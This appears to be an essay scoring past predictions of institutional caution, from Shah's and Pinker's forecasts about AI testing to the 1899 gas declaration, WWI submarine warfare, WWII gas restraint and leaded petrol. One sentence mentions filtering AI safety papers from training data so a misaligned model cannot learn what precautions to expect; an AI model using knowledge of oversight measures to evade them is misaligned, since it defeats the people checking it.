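# How well past predictions of caution toward new technologies held up

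## What counts as a prediction of caution and how to score one

A prediction of caution is a dated statement, made before anyone knows the outcome, that institutions (companies, scientific bodies or governments) will handle a technology carefully. Institutional caution means limiting, delaying, testing or monitoring a technology because it may do harm. People have made such predictions about submarines, petrol additives, genetic engineering, social media and artificial intelligence (AI). Many are now decades old, so they can be compared with what happened next.

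The comparison matters because much optimism about dangerous technologies depends on somebody being careful. In August 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley. Shah very roughly guessed a 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without further intervention from longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future). His main reason in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* was that AI would probably develop gradually, so researchers would see failures while they were still small and fix the cause instead of patching the symptoms and redeploying. Shah also thought the institutions building AI would probably be careful, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

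Gradual development gives people the opportunity to correct mistakes, but they still have to take it. Shah expected several people to disagree with him about whether they would. When asked what might change his mind, he mentioned historical case studies of how people had dealt with new technologies.

The psychologist Steven Pinker is more confident in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He writes that AI is like any other technology, developed step by step by engineers and "tested before it is implemented". His evidence is the safety record of rich societies, where death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. That record is impressive, but by Pinker's own account governments and engineers achieved it with feedback from accident statistics, which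 means they learned from deaths. The record is good evidence that institutions eventually become careful, but much weaker evidence that they are careful before anyone has died.

### Forecasts, assurances, commitments and advice

Shah in 2019 and Pinker were both forecasting other people's behavior. Neither ran an AI company or would have had to do the testing.

An assurance is a prediction of caution by a party that would itself have to be careful, or that gains from being believed. Shah's career shows how the same person can move from making other predictions of caution to giving assurances. By 4 December 2025, when Rob Wiblin recorded an interview with him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Shah was head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities.)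 He told Wiblin that the company does care about safety. He said that before any launch it checks, for example, whether a model will help to write a suicide note or incite violence, and if the results are bad enough "we won't launch that model". Shah stressed that he was speaking for himself and not for Google, but his remarks still count as an assurance because he worked for the company whose caution he was describing.

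People who give assurances have an incentive to sound reassuring, which is a reason to keep a separate tally of how assurances turn out. Calling a statement an assurance doesn't imply that the speaker is dishonest. Insiders often know more than outside forecasters, and they can be frank. When Wiblin asked Shah a listener's question about whether his team could veto a launch, Shah answered that its role is advisory and that Google's chief executive has the final say.

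A conditional commitment is a promise to stop or change course if a stated kind of evidence appears. That makes it easier to check than a general promise to be responsible, but only once the evidence appears. Shah compares a commitment to tying yourself to the mast, and doubts that a blog post can bind a company that way. His example is Anthropic, a rival AI company, whose first Responsible Scaling Policy used the word "commit" freely. Later versions softened the language, and the third, released after the interview, mostly dropped the word.

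Shah thinks the softening was right, because opinion about the best safety measures keeps changing. A few years earlier, many researchers wanted to add AI safety papers to models' training data, but many would now rather filter them out, partly so that a misaligned model does not learn what precautions to expect. This is a fair argument for flexibility, but it also means that an outsider learns little more from a commitment its maker can rewrite at will than from an assurance.

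Advice to be careful belongs in none of these groups, and nobody can score it. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote of technologies such as AI that "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment" (quoted by Matthijs Maas in *Paths Untaken*, Verfassungsblog, 2022). Joy was urging people to hold back, so he was not proved wrong when they went ahead. Pinker's remedy for a malevolent, all-powerful computer, "Don't build one", is also advice, although the same essay contains his forecast about testing.

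Advice sometimes contains a forecast. Pinker recalls that in 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told his class of graduate students to stay away from automatic speech recognition because government surveillance was its only conceivable application. His claim about applications was false. It is the only part we can score, because the warning itself cannot be true or false.

### Forms of caution

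"They will be careful" can mean anything from never building a thing to recalling it after people have died. From strongest to weakest, the main forms are these:

1. Non-use: someone able to develop or use a technology does not do so. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a radiological weapon.
2. Moratorium: an agreed or ordered temporary halt to a kind of work, such as the pause that biologists called in 1974 on some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms).
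3. Rules before wide use: a maker has to meet conditions before it can sell or deploy. The rules may come from a government, or from self-regulation, in which an industry or profession writes and enforces its own.
4. Release with monitoring: the product goes out, and its maker or a regulator watches for trouble and corrects it.
5. Withdrawal after harm is shown: leaded petrol left the pumps in this way, after decades of use.

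Restraint, the strongest kind of caution, means that someone who could go ahead with a technology does not, or waits. It includes both non-use and moratoria. Maas uses the word more narrowly, for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely, and treats delay separately. The wider sense is more practical for judging predictions, because people who stop work often do not know whether they will start again.

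Much disagreement about caution is about which form it will take. Pinker predicted that AI developers would test before they implement. Six years later Shah, who works at a company that does such testing, told Wiblin that making tests of dangerous capabilities a condition of each launch is probably a mistake. Launch schedules are tight, so the rule rewards quick tests over good ones. Capabilities also grow fairly smoothly from one model to the next, so he argues that a test of the previous model, or one from a month ago, is enough if a company sets its alarm threshold well below the level it considers dangerous. He makes an exception for a model's inclination to do harm, which can change abruptly between versions. Both men predict that companies will test, but a company that released a model based on last month's results would fit Shah's prediction and contradict Pinker's, read literally.

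In his 2019 interview, Shah gave a similar example of researchers responding to a problem. The discovery that AI systems treated some people unfairly set off a great deal of research into fairness. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the unfairness. This counts as release with monitoring, so a prediction of a moratorium would have been wrong.

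Non-use is the hardest form of caution to recognise, because most technologies that nobody builds are simply unwanted. Maas lists dozens of technologies that governments and firms delayed or dropped, some because of cost, bureaucratic infighting or a belief that the technology would not work. Those cases do not count as caution, which requires that fear of harm played some part.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a stricter test. It looks for cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not have affected that actor directly. One candidate is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates its possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and its cost at about a thousandth of that, yet the countries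 with most to gain have not pursued it. However, according to the same post, it is unclear who could have captured that value, and so whether anyone was really tempted.

Which prediction a case supports depends partly on why the firm was cautious. Shah expected AI companies to be careful because the harm would reach them too. A firm that holds back to protect strangers supports a different and more demanding prediction, that companies will be careful for other people's sake.

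### Three questions and four verdicts

To score a prediction, we first establish who said what and when, and then what institutions did. We then ask whether the caution happened, whether it lasted as long as the prediction implied, and whether it came before wide use of the technology or before serious harm.

A prediction held if the answer to every question is yes. It held in part if the caution happened but came late, ended early, or was weaker than the speaker predicted. It failed if the caution did not happen, or was both late and short-lived. The verdict stays open until the predicted period ends or, for a conditional commitment, until the stated evidence appears. If the promiser weakens the promise before then, that counts against it on the second question. Predictions that nobody will hold back are scored on the same questions with the answers reversed.

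PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates political promises by their outcomes and ignores intentions. *The Obameter*, its tracker of 533 promises by Barack Obama, rates each as Kept, Compromise or Broken, with interim labels such as Stalled for unfinished ones. A pledge that Congress blocked counts as broken. PolitiFact's tracker of Donald Trump's second-term promises, which PBS carried, also uses measurable outcomes, with five ratings. The same rule suits predictions of caution toward technology. If a company's engineers wanted a delay but were overruled, the company should be scored as not having delayed.

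The question about timing is the strictest of the three, and PolitiFact's ratings have no counterpart to it. A manufacturer that promises to withdraw a product once somebody proves harm can score no better than "held in part", even if it keeps its word. Timing matters because people cite predictions of caution as a reason to expect safety, and a safety test that comes two years late, unlike a late tax cut, may be no use to anyone.

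A prediction of caution can be scored without deciding whether the danger was real. In the late 1990s, programmers feared that old software would read the year 2000 as 1900 and fail. Pinker, in a 2018 newspaper essay, puts the worldwide cost of reprogramming at a hundred billion dollars, and points out that many countries and small businesses did nothing and had no problems either. Someone who predicted in 1997 that institutions would take the bug seriously would have been right, even though the hazard was tiny by Pinker's reckoning.

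Caution can also lead to deaths. AI Impacts estimates that human challenge trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of people. Ethical objections, enforced by the boards that review medical research, prevented any such trial until several vaccines had been approved. A prediction that medicine would be cautious was correct in this case, whether or not the caution was good. Recombinant DNA prompted elaborate precautions against epidemics that never came, while leaded petrol did enormous damage as its makers kept selling it.

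It is also much harder to establish whether a danger was real than whether a firm or government paused. Pauses and their lengths are usually on record, but when caution prevents harm, it removes the evidence that it was needed. The countries that did not prepare for the millennium bug provide a rough control group, which most technologies lack.

### Base rates and the uneven record

Once enough predictions have verdicts, they can be used to calculate a base rate, which is the share of comparable past cases in which something happened. A forecaster starts from the base rate before looking at the details of a new case. The cases the forecaster judges comparable are called the reference class.

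In January 2013, PolitiFact rated about 47 percent of the promises from Obama's first campaign as kept, 26 percent as compromises and 23 percent as broken, according to WUKY's *On Campaign Promises Report Card, Obama Did 'Pretty Well'* (2013). Someone who knew nothing else about another of his promises could reasonably have started with a 47 percent chance that he would keep it, or 73 percent if a compromise counts as keeping it. The three shares add up to only 96 percent, presumably because some promises were still unresolved. Leaving those out raises the 47 percent to 49.

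So one list gives several base rates, depending on what counts as success. The choice of reference class can matter even more. Promises that need a vote in Congress might be kept less often than those the president can carry out alone, in which case the overall rate would overstate their chances. An AI company's promise to test its models might belong with chemical manufacturers' assurances, scientists' moratoria, or that company's own earlier promises. No formula picks the right class, so choosing one requires an argument about which features of a case affect whether people are careful.

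PolitiFact also had a long list of promises to work through. Nobody kept such a list for predictions of caution. An executive's testimony to a legislative committee is recorded and dated, but an engineer's remark over lunch that the firm would surely run more tests is not. Any collection of old predictions may therefore be distorted by a selection effect, in which some cases are more likely than others to be remembered or recorded.

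The record of what institutions did is also patchy. Maas observes that people remember new weapons and failed arms treaties but largely forget technologies that were proposed and never built. He suspects that his own long list is an undercount, since it contains only cases that became public. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, find the same gap in AI, where outsiders see little of the decisions about whether to build a system. Few people have searched for such cases, either. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last updated in October 2023, listed three cases that the group had investigated and eleven more that seemed plausible but that it had not yet examined.

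## Submarines and poison gas, 1899 to 1945

In 1899 governments met at The Hague to agree on limits to war. On 29 July most of them promised, in the Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases", weapons that hardly existed yet. This was an assurance, because the governments that made the promise would have to keep it themselves.

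Germany, France, Russia and Austria-Hungary signed that day and ratified in September 1900, according to the entry *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles* in the Dutch government's treaty database. Britain joined only in August 1907, and the United States never did. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, argued that future weapons might prove decisive without causing needless suffering, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons. A columnist of the period, whose column is in the archive Utah Digital Newspapers, imagined shells that would knock a whole army unconscious, so that one side could win without killing anybody. The columnist found it odd that 24 of the 26 powers had agreed to give up gas but declined to ban submarines.

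The declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and it lapsed as soon as an outsider joined either side. The United States was not a party, so its entry into the First World War in April 1917 ended the declaration's force for everyone, though by then no one was observing it.

French soldiers fired rifle grenades filled with tear gas from August 1914, according to 1914-1918-online's *Gas Warfare*, and German gunners tried shells with chemical irritants that October and again in January 1915. None of these weapons worked well. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops released chlorine from 5,730 cylinders along a six-kilometre front.

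A cylinder is not a projectile, so the attack arguably complied with the letter of the declaration. Both sides later fired gas shells, which were harder to justify. In *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism* (2017), the legal historian Miloš Vec describes how German jurists defended Germany's shells. They argued that if a shell also scattered metal fragments, spreading gas was not its "sole object". They also claimed that France had broken the declaration first, a defence that modern scholars reject. Fritz Haber, the chemist who planned the German gas campaign, later said that the chief of the general staff had apparently reviewed the legality of gas himself and was convinced that his orders broke no law.

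When the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) appealed to both sides in February 1918 to stop using gas, the Allies described their own use as a reprisal. As Vec points out, they conceded by this excuse that the rule existed. The states that gave the 1899 assurance broke it in the first months of the first general war between them, and afterwards its wording served mainly as a source of arguments. They had given up very little in 1899, since none of them had a gas weapon of much value.

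### A short story and eight experts

The Hague conference did not restrict submarines, but older customs of war at sea, known as the prize rules, applied to them as to any other warship. A warship could stop and search a merchant vessel, and take it to port if it carried supplies for the enemy, but could not simply sink it.

In July 1914, a month before the First World War, the Strand Magazine published "Danger!", a story by Arthur Conan Doyle. A small country called Norland is about to lose a war with Britain when one of its officers, Captain Sirius, sends eight submarines to sink ships bringing in food. He ignores warnings, rules and neutral flags. Wheat prices soar, crowds riot for bread, and Britain makes peace after 33 days, by Price's count in *Danger! Conan Doyle and the Submarine* (1996). Conan Doyle wanted Britain to grow more food and dig a Channel tunnel.

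The magazine printed naval experts' views alongside. The Weekly Dispatch reprinted eight of these views in *Stolen Blockade Plan* on 21 February 1915, after a real submarine blockade had begun.

Several experts doubted that submarines were so capable. Admiral Sir Compton Domvile thought it very unlikely that a submarine could stay at sea so long without refuelling. Fred T. Jane, editor of the reference book *Fighting Ships*, did not think submarines could yet do such damage. He added that crews who sank neutral ships should be hanged without trial, but this can't be scored as a prediction because it is advice. Admiral Sir William Kennedy could not believe that such a small force would destroy Britain's whole import trade, though he conceded that a few daring crews might do a lot of harm first.

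Others took the danger more seriously. Admiral Sir Edward Seymour said that, with very good luck, submarines might do what they did in the story. Arnold White, a naval historian, thought Conan Doyle had found the empire's weak point, and expected the threat to come from a great power that also had overseas trade to guard. Frank Bullen, a writer of sea stories, called the events "eminently probable".

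The other two men relied on the enemy's restraint. Admiral Penrose-Fitzgerald did not think that "any civilised nation will torpedo unarmed and defenceless merchant ships". Admiral W. H. Henderson thought the job would take many more submarines, but he also predicted that nobody would sink neutral vessels. The Weekly Dispatch reported him as saying that no nation would permit it and that the officers responsible could be shot. The BBC's *Arthur Conan Doyle's eerie vision of the future of war* gives the same forecast but quotes him as saying instead that such acts would "recoil on the heads of the perpetrators".

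Two out of eight is not a reliable measure of how common this faith was. Price counts seven retired admirals among the original contributors, but the Weekly Dispatch reprinted only five, and its editors already knew what Germany was doing when they reprinted them.

The government had also received a private warning, in a memorandum that Lord Fisher, a former professional head of the navy, wrote early in 1914. Members of Parliament who asked about it in March 1918 described it as a warning that German submarines would attack British commerce. The minister Andrew Bonar Law replied that the memorandum had not gone to the Board of Admiralty or the Committee of Imperial Defence, but that he understood the prime minister and the First Lord of the Admiralty had received it personally (Hansard, 1918).

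The First Lord, Winston Churchill, later printed his plan for protecting trade, revised in April 1914, in *The World Crisis, Volume 1* (1923). The plan covers attacks by cruisers and armed liners but does not mention submarines. Churchill thought that Britain had too many ships and harbours for raiders to interrupt its trade seriously, and he hoped to avoid convoys, which he called a "cumbrous and inconvenient measure". It is unclear from the plan whether he trusted the Germans not to use submarines against trade or doubted that their submarines were capable of it. Either way, Britain had prepared little for the attack that Fisher predicted.

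### What the rules cost a submarine

Submarines quickly proved effective against warships. In September 1914 a single German submarine sank three British cruisers within an hour, killing more than 1,400 men. Even so, Sir John Jellicoe, who commanded Britain's main fleet, wrote to Churchill on 30 September that submarines could not hurt overseas commerce. On 20 October a German submarine sank its first merchant ship, the Glitra, off Norway.

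Around the turn of the year Grand Admiral von Tirpitz, head of the German navy office, told an American newspaper that submarines should attack all enemy merchant ships. The Spectator (1915), a British weekly, called this "unmitigated murder", because a submarine could hardly ever save the people on board. On 4 February Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone, where its submarines would sink merchant ships, including neutral ones, without warning. The campaign began on 18 February. According to a report held by the National Library of New Zealand, Churchill told the Commons that no civilised state had ever practised warfare of this kind.

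Price explains why the old rules suited submarines badly. To stop a merchant ship, a submarine had to surface, which exposed it to attack and gave up its main advantage, being hidden. It also had too few men to sail a captured ship into port, and no room for the crew of a ship it sank.

Britain made it even more dangerous for German submarines to follow the rules and warn merchant ships before attacking. According to Churchill, the Admiralty put defensive guns on 54 merchant ships in the first weeks of the war. In February 1915 The Spectator reported that private donors were offering substantial cash prizes to merchant captains who rammed a submarine. The navy also sent out decoy ships with hidden guns. These measures were reasonable defences, but each gave German captains another reason to fire without warning.

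Penrose-Fitzgerald had grounds for his view. By July 1914 a submarine had sunk a ship in war only once, in 1864, and the custom of sparing merchant crews was much older than the submarine. But he was judging from a period when Germany lost nothing by following the custom. By February 1915 Germany was at war with Britain, which imported much of its food and was blockading German trade, so restraint meant leaving a promising weapon unused.

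Germany later showed some restraint. On 7 May 1915 a submarine torpedoed the liner Lusitania, killing 1,198 people, 128 of them Americans. After the outcry Germany soon limited its attacks to British ships. Its naval commanders resented the concessions and spent much of 1916 weakening them, and in February 1917 Germany returned to attacking all merchant shipping bound for Britain. Submarines sank 1,845,000 tons of Allied and neutral shipping between February and April. By April they were sinking one in every four ships that entered the war zone, and Britain had about six weeks' food left. The British navy then adopted the convoys that Churchill had hoped to do without, and losses became bearable.

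Penrose-Fitzgerald's forecast failed, and so did Henderson's about neutral ships. Germany showed restraint only after serious harm, and the restraint did not last, so neither forecast counts as "held in part". Henderson was right that the sinkings would backfire on Germany, since they helped to bring the United States into the war, but that took more than two years. Fisher's and Bullen's opposite predictions held.

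The technical doubters did rather better. Eight submarines could not have starved Britain in 33 days, and Germany began the war with fewer than thirty. In the Weekly Dispatch in February 1915, Conan Doyle himself called the German blockade murderous but futile. He thought the real danger would have come if the war had started five years later, but it came a little over two years after he wrote.

### The gas war that did not come

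Churchill wrote in 1923 that torture and cannibalism were the only expedients the civilised states had denied themselves in the First World War, and that these were of doubtful use anyway. The ICRC (2019) published an essay on whether the war showed that moral objections to new weapons were a luxury of peacetime. Between the wars, many people had already concluded that this was true of objections to gas, and they expected far more gas to be used in the next war.

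*Preparing for Poison Warfare* (Schmidt, 2017) gives two estimates that the British public heard: that a single large gas bomb on Piccadilly Circus would kill everyone in central London, and that 40 tons of the newest agents would kill every Londoner. Governments used the threat to speed up civil defence. Leningrad and Kiev held gas drills in 1928, and Britain gave out more than 30 million gas masks after the Munich crisis of 1938 and Hitler's seizure of the rest of Czechoslovakia.

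The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons, but it set up no inspections and in practice was only a promise not to use them first. Intelligence suggested that almost every signatory was working on offensive gas weapons. When war began in 1939, Britain, France and Germany all pledged to respect the protocol, but none trusted the others to do so for long.

All three kept the pledge on the battlefield. Germany murdered prisoners with gas in its extermination camps, but its army did not use gas against enemy troops or cities on any significant scale, and neither did the Allies.

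The clearest evidence of the reasons comes from July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London and Churchill, by then prime minister, wanted to break the pledge. He told his Chiefs of Staff that he might ask them to "drench Germany with poison gas" if it became a matter of life or death or would shorten the war by a year, and he ordered a study "in cold blood". He thought it absurd to worry about morality, since everybody had used gas in the last war, and he compared the change in opinion about bombing cities to changing fashions in skirts.

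Britain had made more than 40,000 tons of mustard gas during the war, and the British Chiefs of Staff drew up a plan to drop phosgene on twenty German cities or mustard gas on sixty. But they advised against carrying it out. They expected Germany to retaliate at once, with London as the main target, and thought it might force Allied prisoners to work in contaminated areas. In France, gas could help to break the German lines, but it could also slow the Allied advance and turn the local population against the troops. General Ismay, Churchill's military adviser, conceded that the Allies could drop far more gas than the Germans, but argued that the German government could control its cowed population under gas attack, while the British public would not stay quiet. Churchill was hardly convinced, but he accepted the advice.

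Historians usually attribute the decision not to use gas to fear of retaliation, military inconvenience or moral taboo. The British papers directly support the first two. The case for a taboo is weaker, because Churchill dismissed it and the planners reached their conclusion without relying on it. But it may have influenced people who did not put it in writing. Churchill complained of "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists", so he had presumably met some moral objections. Schmidt also thinks senior officers who wanted to keep gas out of the war may have overstated Allied readiness, so that they could argue against using gas without seeming unprepared.

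The exceptions suggest that fear of retaliation was what restrained the use of gas. Spain used gas in Morocco in the 1920s, Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China. None of the victims could retaliate with gas, and neither could the prisoners in the German camps. Italy had been a party to the 1899 declaration since 1900, and Ethiopia joined on 9 August 1935, shortly before the invasion, but this did not stop Italy from using gas.

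Britain's inability to retaliate in kind also helps to explain Germany's submarine campaign. The British blockade had already driven most German merchant ships off the seas, leaving few to sink in return. When Germany used gas at Ypres, the Allies likewise had no comparable weapon ready. By 1939, every major power in Europe expected a gas attack to bring immediate retaliation.

Germany's reasons for not starting gas warfare in the Second World War are harder to establish. It had nerve gas, which Allied intelligence knew almost nothing about, but Hitler did not order its use even in the last weeks of the war. Moral scruple is an unlikely reason, given what his government was doing in the camps. British intelligence concluded in April 1945 that Germany seemed both unwilling and unprepared to start gas warfare, which leaves open how much each factor mattered.

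The forecast of mass gas attacks was wrong for Europe, but it would have been right if limited to countries that could not retaliate. The pledges of 1939 were kept, which counts as caution because it was partly due to fear of harm, but British planners worried most about harm to their own side. The British decision of 1944 would not meet AI Impacts' stricter test, which requires an actor to have given something up to spare other people.

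## Leaded petrol, 1921 to today

Fear of retaliation kept armies from using poison gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. A company that sells the public a poisonous product such as leaded petrol faces no threat of retaliation in kind, so it needs some other reason to be careful.

A petrol engine draws fuel and air into a cylinder, compresses the mixture with a piston and lights it with a spark. Compressing the mixture more tightly gets more work from each gallon, but with the petrol of the 1910s it made engines "knock". Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, explained in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) that the fuel in a knocking engine burned sixty or seventy times faster than normal, making a noise that worried drivers and could mean damage to the engine.

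On 9 December 1921 Kettering's laboratory found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead would stop the knock in a gallon of petrol. A penny's worth was enough, according to Kovarik's history *Ethyl* (2005). In 1923 Thomas Midgley, who ran the fuel research and later developed CFCs, calculated that leaded petrol could take a fifth of the market and earn three cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. Other additives also worked, but General Motors expected to make more money from lead. Ethyl alcohol had the same effect at 10 to 20 percent of the fuel, and Midgley had called it "the fuel of the future" in a 1922 memo.

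Lead was already well known as a poison. Roman writers described its effects on workers, and the physician Alice Hamilton had found more than 500 cases of lead poisoning in a study of Illinois industry. Several scientists warned General Motors about tetraethyl lead. The Public Health Service asked in 1922 whether it might be a "serious menace to public health". Midgley replied that the question had received very serious consideration, although nobody had yet collected experimental data. While recovering from lead poisoning, he told an oil engineer that exhaust did not contain enough lead to worry about, according to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

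In October 1924 five men died within a week at Standard Oil's new tetraethyl lead plant at Bayway, New Jersey. Some had become violent or snatched at insects that weren't there. Other workers had already died in Dayton, Ohio, where General Motors had its laboratory, and at a DuPont factory. Counts vary, but Kovarik's figures for the three sites total at least 19 deaths. Midgley poured tetraethyl lead over his hands in front of reporters and blamed the workers for not following instructions. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol.

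The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, stopped selling it on 5 May 1925. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, had suggested the halt, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959). The moratorium lasted about a year, but it came after deaths and after motorists had bought some 300 million gallons of leaded petrol. Sales also continued around Dayton and Cincinnati, Ohio, and around Savannah and Atlanta, Georgia.

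### The promise to stop

Cumming called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925. He told attendees that no federal law would let his service control interstate shipments of tetraethyl lead, even if the substance proved harmful. But assurances given to him and to the public made him "quite certain" that nobody would have to use force in that case.

Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician who did research for the Ethyl company, assured the conference that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, distribution "will be discontinued from that moment". But he added that industry could not throw away so valuable a material on the basis of opinions. Frank Howard, speaking for the companies, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that only proof should stop it. The transcript appears with the report of the committee that the conference set up, Howell, Chesley and colleagues'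 *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926).

Kehoe's conditional commitment set a rule that a product stays in use until somebody demonstrates harm. This rule puts the burden of proof on those who fear the product, while its makers need only find fault with their evidence. Two physicians at the conference, Joseph Aub of Harvard and M. DeM. Touart, who had treated poisoned workers, proposed the opposite rule, that the petrol stay off the market until somebody showed it was safe. The two rules give similar results if research is quick and independent, but if it is slow or the seller pays for it, Kehoe's rule lets the exposure continue in the meantime.

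Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought the danger was already clear enough. He had worked on the medical side of America's war gases, and said the country had made phosgene and mustard gas without poisoning the workers. He estimated that someone who spent ten hours in a busy street where cars burned leaded petrol would inhale about half a milligram of lead. One authority thought that twice that amount every day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Henderson also said the developers had asked him to investigate, and read out the date, March 1922, from his correspondence. He offered to do it if he could work freely, and they dropped the matter.

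Hamilton, by then at Harvard, predicted that caution would not last. She said that a factory might control lead, but that controlling it across the whole country would take "eternal vigilance", which nobody who knew the American temperament would expect. She asked the chemists to find an alternative to lead. During the First World War, a solvent used on British aircraft had killed 12 workers, and British chemists had found a substitute by 1917, when the country badly needed planes.

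Kettering had told the conference that alcohol and some other fuels prevented knock but could not solve the problem for most ordinary petrol. This was misleading at best. His laboratory had studied alcohol since 1916, according to Kovarik, and a few months after the conference Howard wrote to him that blends of petrol and benzol (benzene) matched or beat Standard's leaded petrol. Howard himself told the conference that such blends had made up 70 percent of the petrol sold in Baltimore in 1923. He also pointed out that benzol is poisonous, so not every alternative was an improvement. But the New York World reported that the organisers had planned to hear from inventors of other additives and decided at the last minute that the subject was outside the conference's scope.

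The conference endorsed the halt in sales and asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, who were to report by January if possible. It insisted that only public money fund their investigation.

### The report of January 1926

The committee studied men in Dayton and Cincinnati, where some fleets had used leaded petrol since 1923 and still had supplies, because it could not wait for a new group of people to breathe exhaust for years. The U.S. Public Health Service's 1926 bulletin describes the 252 adult men in five groups. The last group worked in two plants with dangerous amounts of lead dust, which allowed the investigators to check that their tests could detect lead poisoning.

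| Group | Men | Share with more than 0.3 mg of lead per gram of ash in faeces |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers, ordinary petrol | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers, leaded petrol | 77 | 2% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | 6% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 15% |
| Workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | over 80% |

One physician took each man's work history and gave him a random number. The other examiners did not know who had been exposed (U.S. Public Health Service, 1926, committee's letter to Cumming). They measured lead in faeces, counted red blood cells with the speckling that lead causes, and tested forearm strength.

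The drivers who used leaded petrol had absorbed no more lead than the others. The garage workers apparently had absorbed more, and those with the heaviest exposure had absorbed the most. The comparison was weak, though, because 6 percent of 21 men is about one man. Nobody in the groups that used leaded petrol had recognisable lead poisoning.

The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. It acknowledged that its sample was small and that the typical exposure had lasted only about two years. It also warned that wider use might create very different conditions, and that even slight storage of lead might eventually cause poisoning or chronic disease in susceptible people. It therefore said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the government to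 ask Congress for money to continue it. The committee said that it should be possible to follow wider use closely and find out whether leaded petrol endangered the public.

The committee's report can be read as predicting that public authorities would keep watch and that the states would tighten their rules if the evidence changed. The committee was letting a suspect product back on sale, and it offered continued study as the safeguard against its own possible error. Strictly, though, "must not lapse" is advice, and the statement about following wider use describes only what was possible.

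Some of the criticism of the committee relies on hindsight. All the deaths it knew of came from making or mixing the concentrated liquid. Its study had comparison groups, examiners who did not know who was exposed, public funding and a test that plainly worked. It gave a fair answer to the question of whether two years of ordinary use had made the men it studied recognisably ill.

That answer was not enough to justify selling leaded petrol to a whole country. Even if an illness had struck one in fifty exposed garage workers, there was about a one-in-three chance that none of the 57 men would have it. The study included no women or children. To judge the general public's exposure, the committee had an Ethyl laboratory test which suggested that 70 percent of the lead stayed in the engine. One member, Reid Hunt, used the test to make a "very tentative" estimate of the lead in street air. According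 to Kovarik, later measurements showed that this estimate was far too low. Another member, David Edsall, had said in May 1925 that only very extensive studies over a long time could show how serious the hazard was, but he signed the committee's report, which was finished in seven months.

The members could have recommended continuing the halt during a longer study. They instead asked whether there were grounds for a ban, and in doing so accepted a mild form of Kehoe's rule. Still, the report was widely acceptable at the time. A second conference, which Hamilton attended, adopted it unanimously on 19 January 1926.

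### Who kept watch

The Public Health Service drafted regulations for the states, and the state health officers approved them in May 1926. The regulations required medical examinations for workers, ventilation, warning signs at pumps and a limit of about three cubic centimetres of tetraethyl lead per gallon. That limit followed commercial practice and had no basis in health research. The president of the Ethyl company promised to follow the rules voluntarily, which apparently removed the pressure for legislation. No state adopted them. In 1959 there were still no state or federal laws on the health aspects of the additive, according to the Public Health Service.

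Self-regulation worked fairly well for people who made and mixed the additive. As of 1959, the Public Health Service knew of no poisonings in those jobs since 1926. The rules did not cover cleaning storage tanks, which by 1940 had poisoned 80 people and killed about 15 of them. The Ethyl company then began supervising every tank cleaning in the country, and these poisonings almost stopped. The condition that proper regulations should control leaded petrol was therefore partly met, because the company followed the rules but they never became law.

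Research on the health of the public went less well, because the 1925 conference's condition that only public money should pay for it lasted for one investigation. In *A Study of the Health Hazards Associated with the Distribution and Use* of leaded petrol (1928), Kehoe, Thamann and colleagues explain that the 1926 report had found no immediate danger, so it was thought that industry rather than the public should pay for further studies. The Ethyl company paid for theirs, though the Public Health Service helped to plan it and saw the data.

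Their study covered 164 men who worked with leaded petrol, more than the committee had examined, and some had been under observation for over four years. But these were again working men, chosen for their unusually heavy exposure. If they were well, Kehoe could argue that the public had even less to fear. That argument works for healthy adult men but not for small children, whose developing nervous systems are more easily damaged.

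Kehoe also found lead in almost everybody he tested, including men from Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold leaded petrol. He concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless below a certain level. Aub had disputed this at the 1925 conference because his group at Harvard had found no lead in the stools of normal people. The Columbus results showed that petrol wasn't the only source, but the lead wasn't necessarily natural, since a modern city has plenty of other sources.

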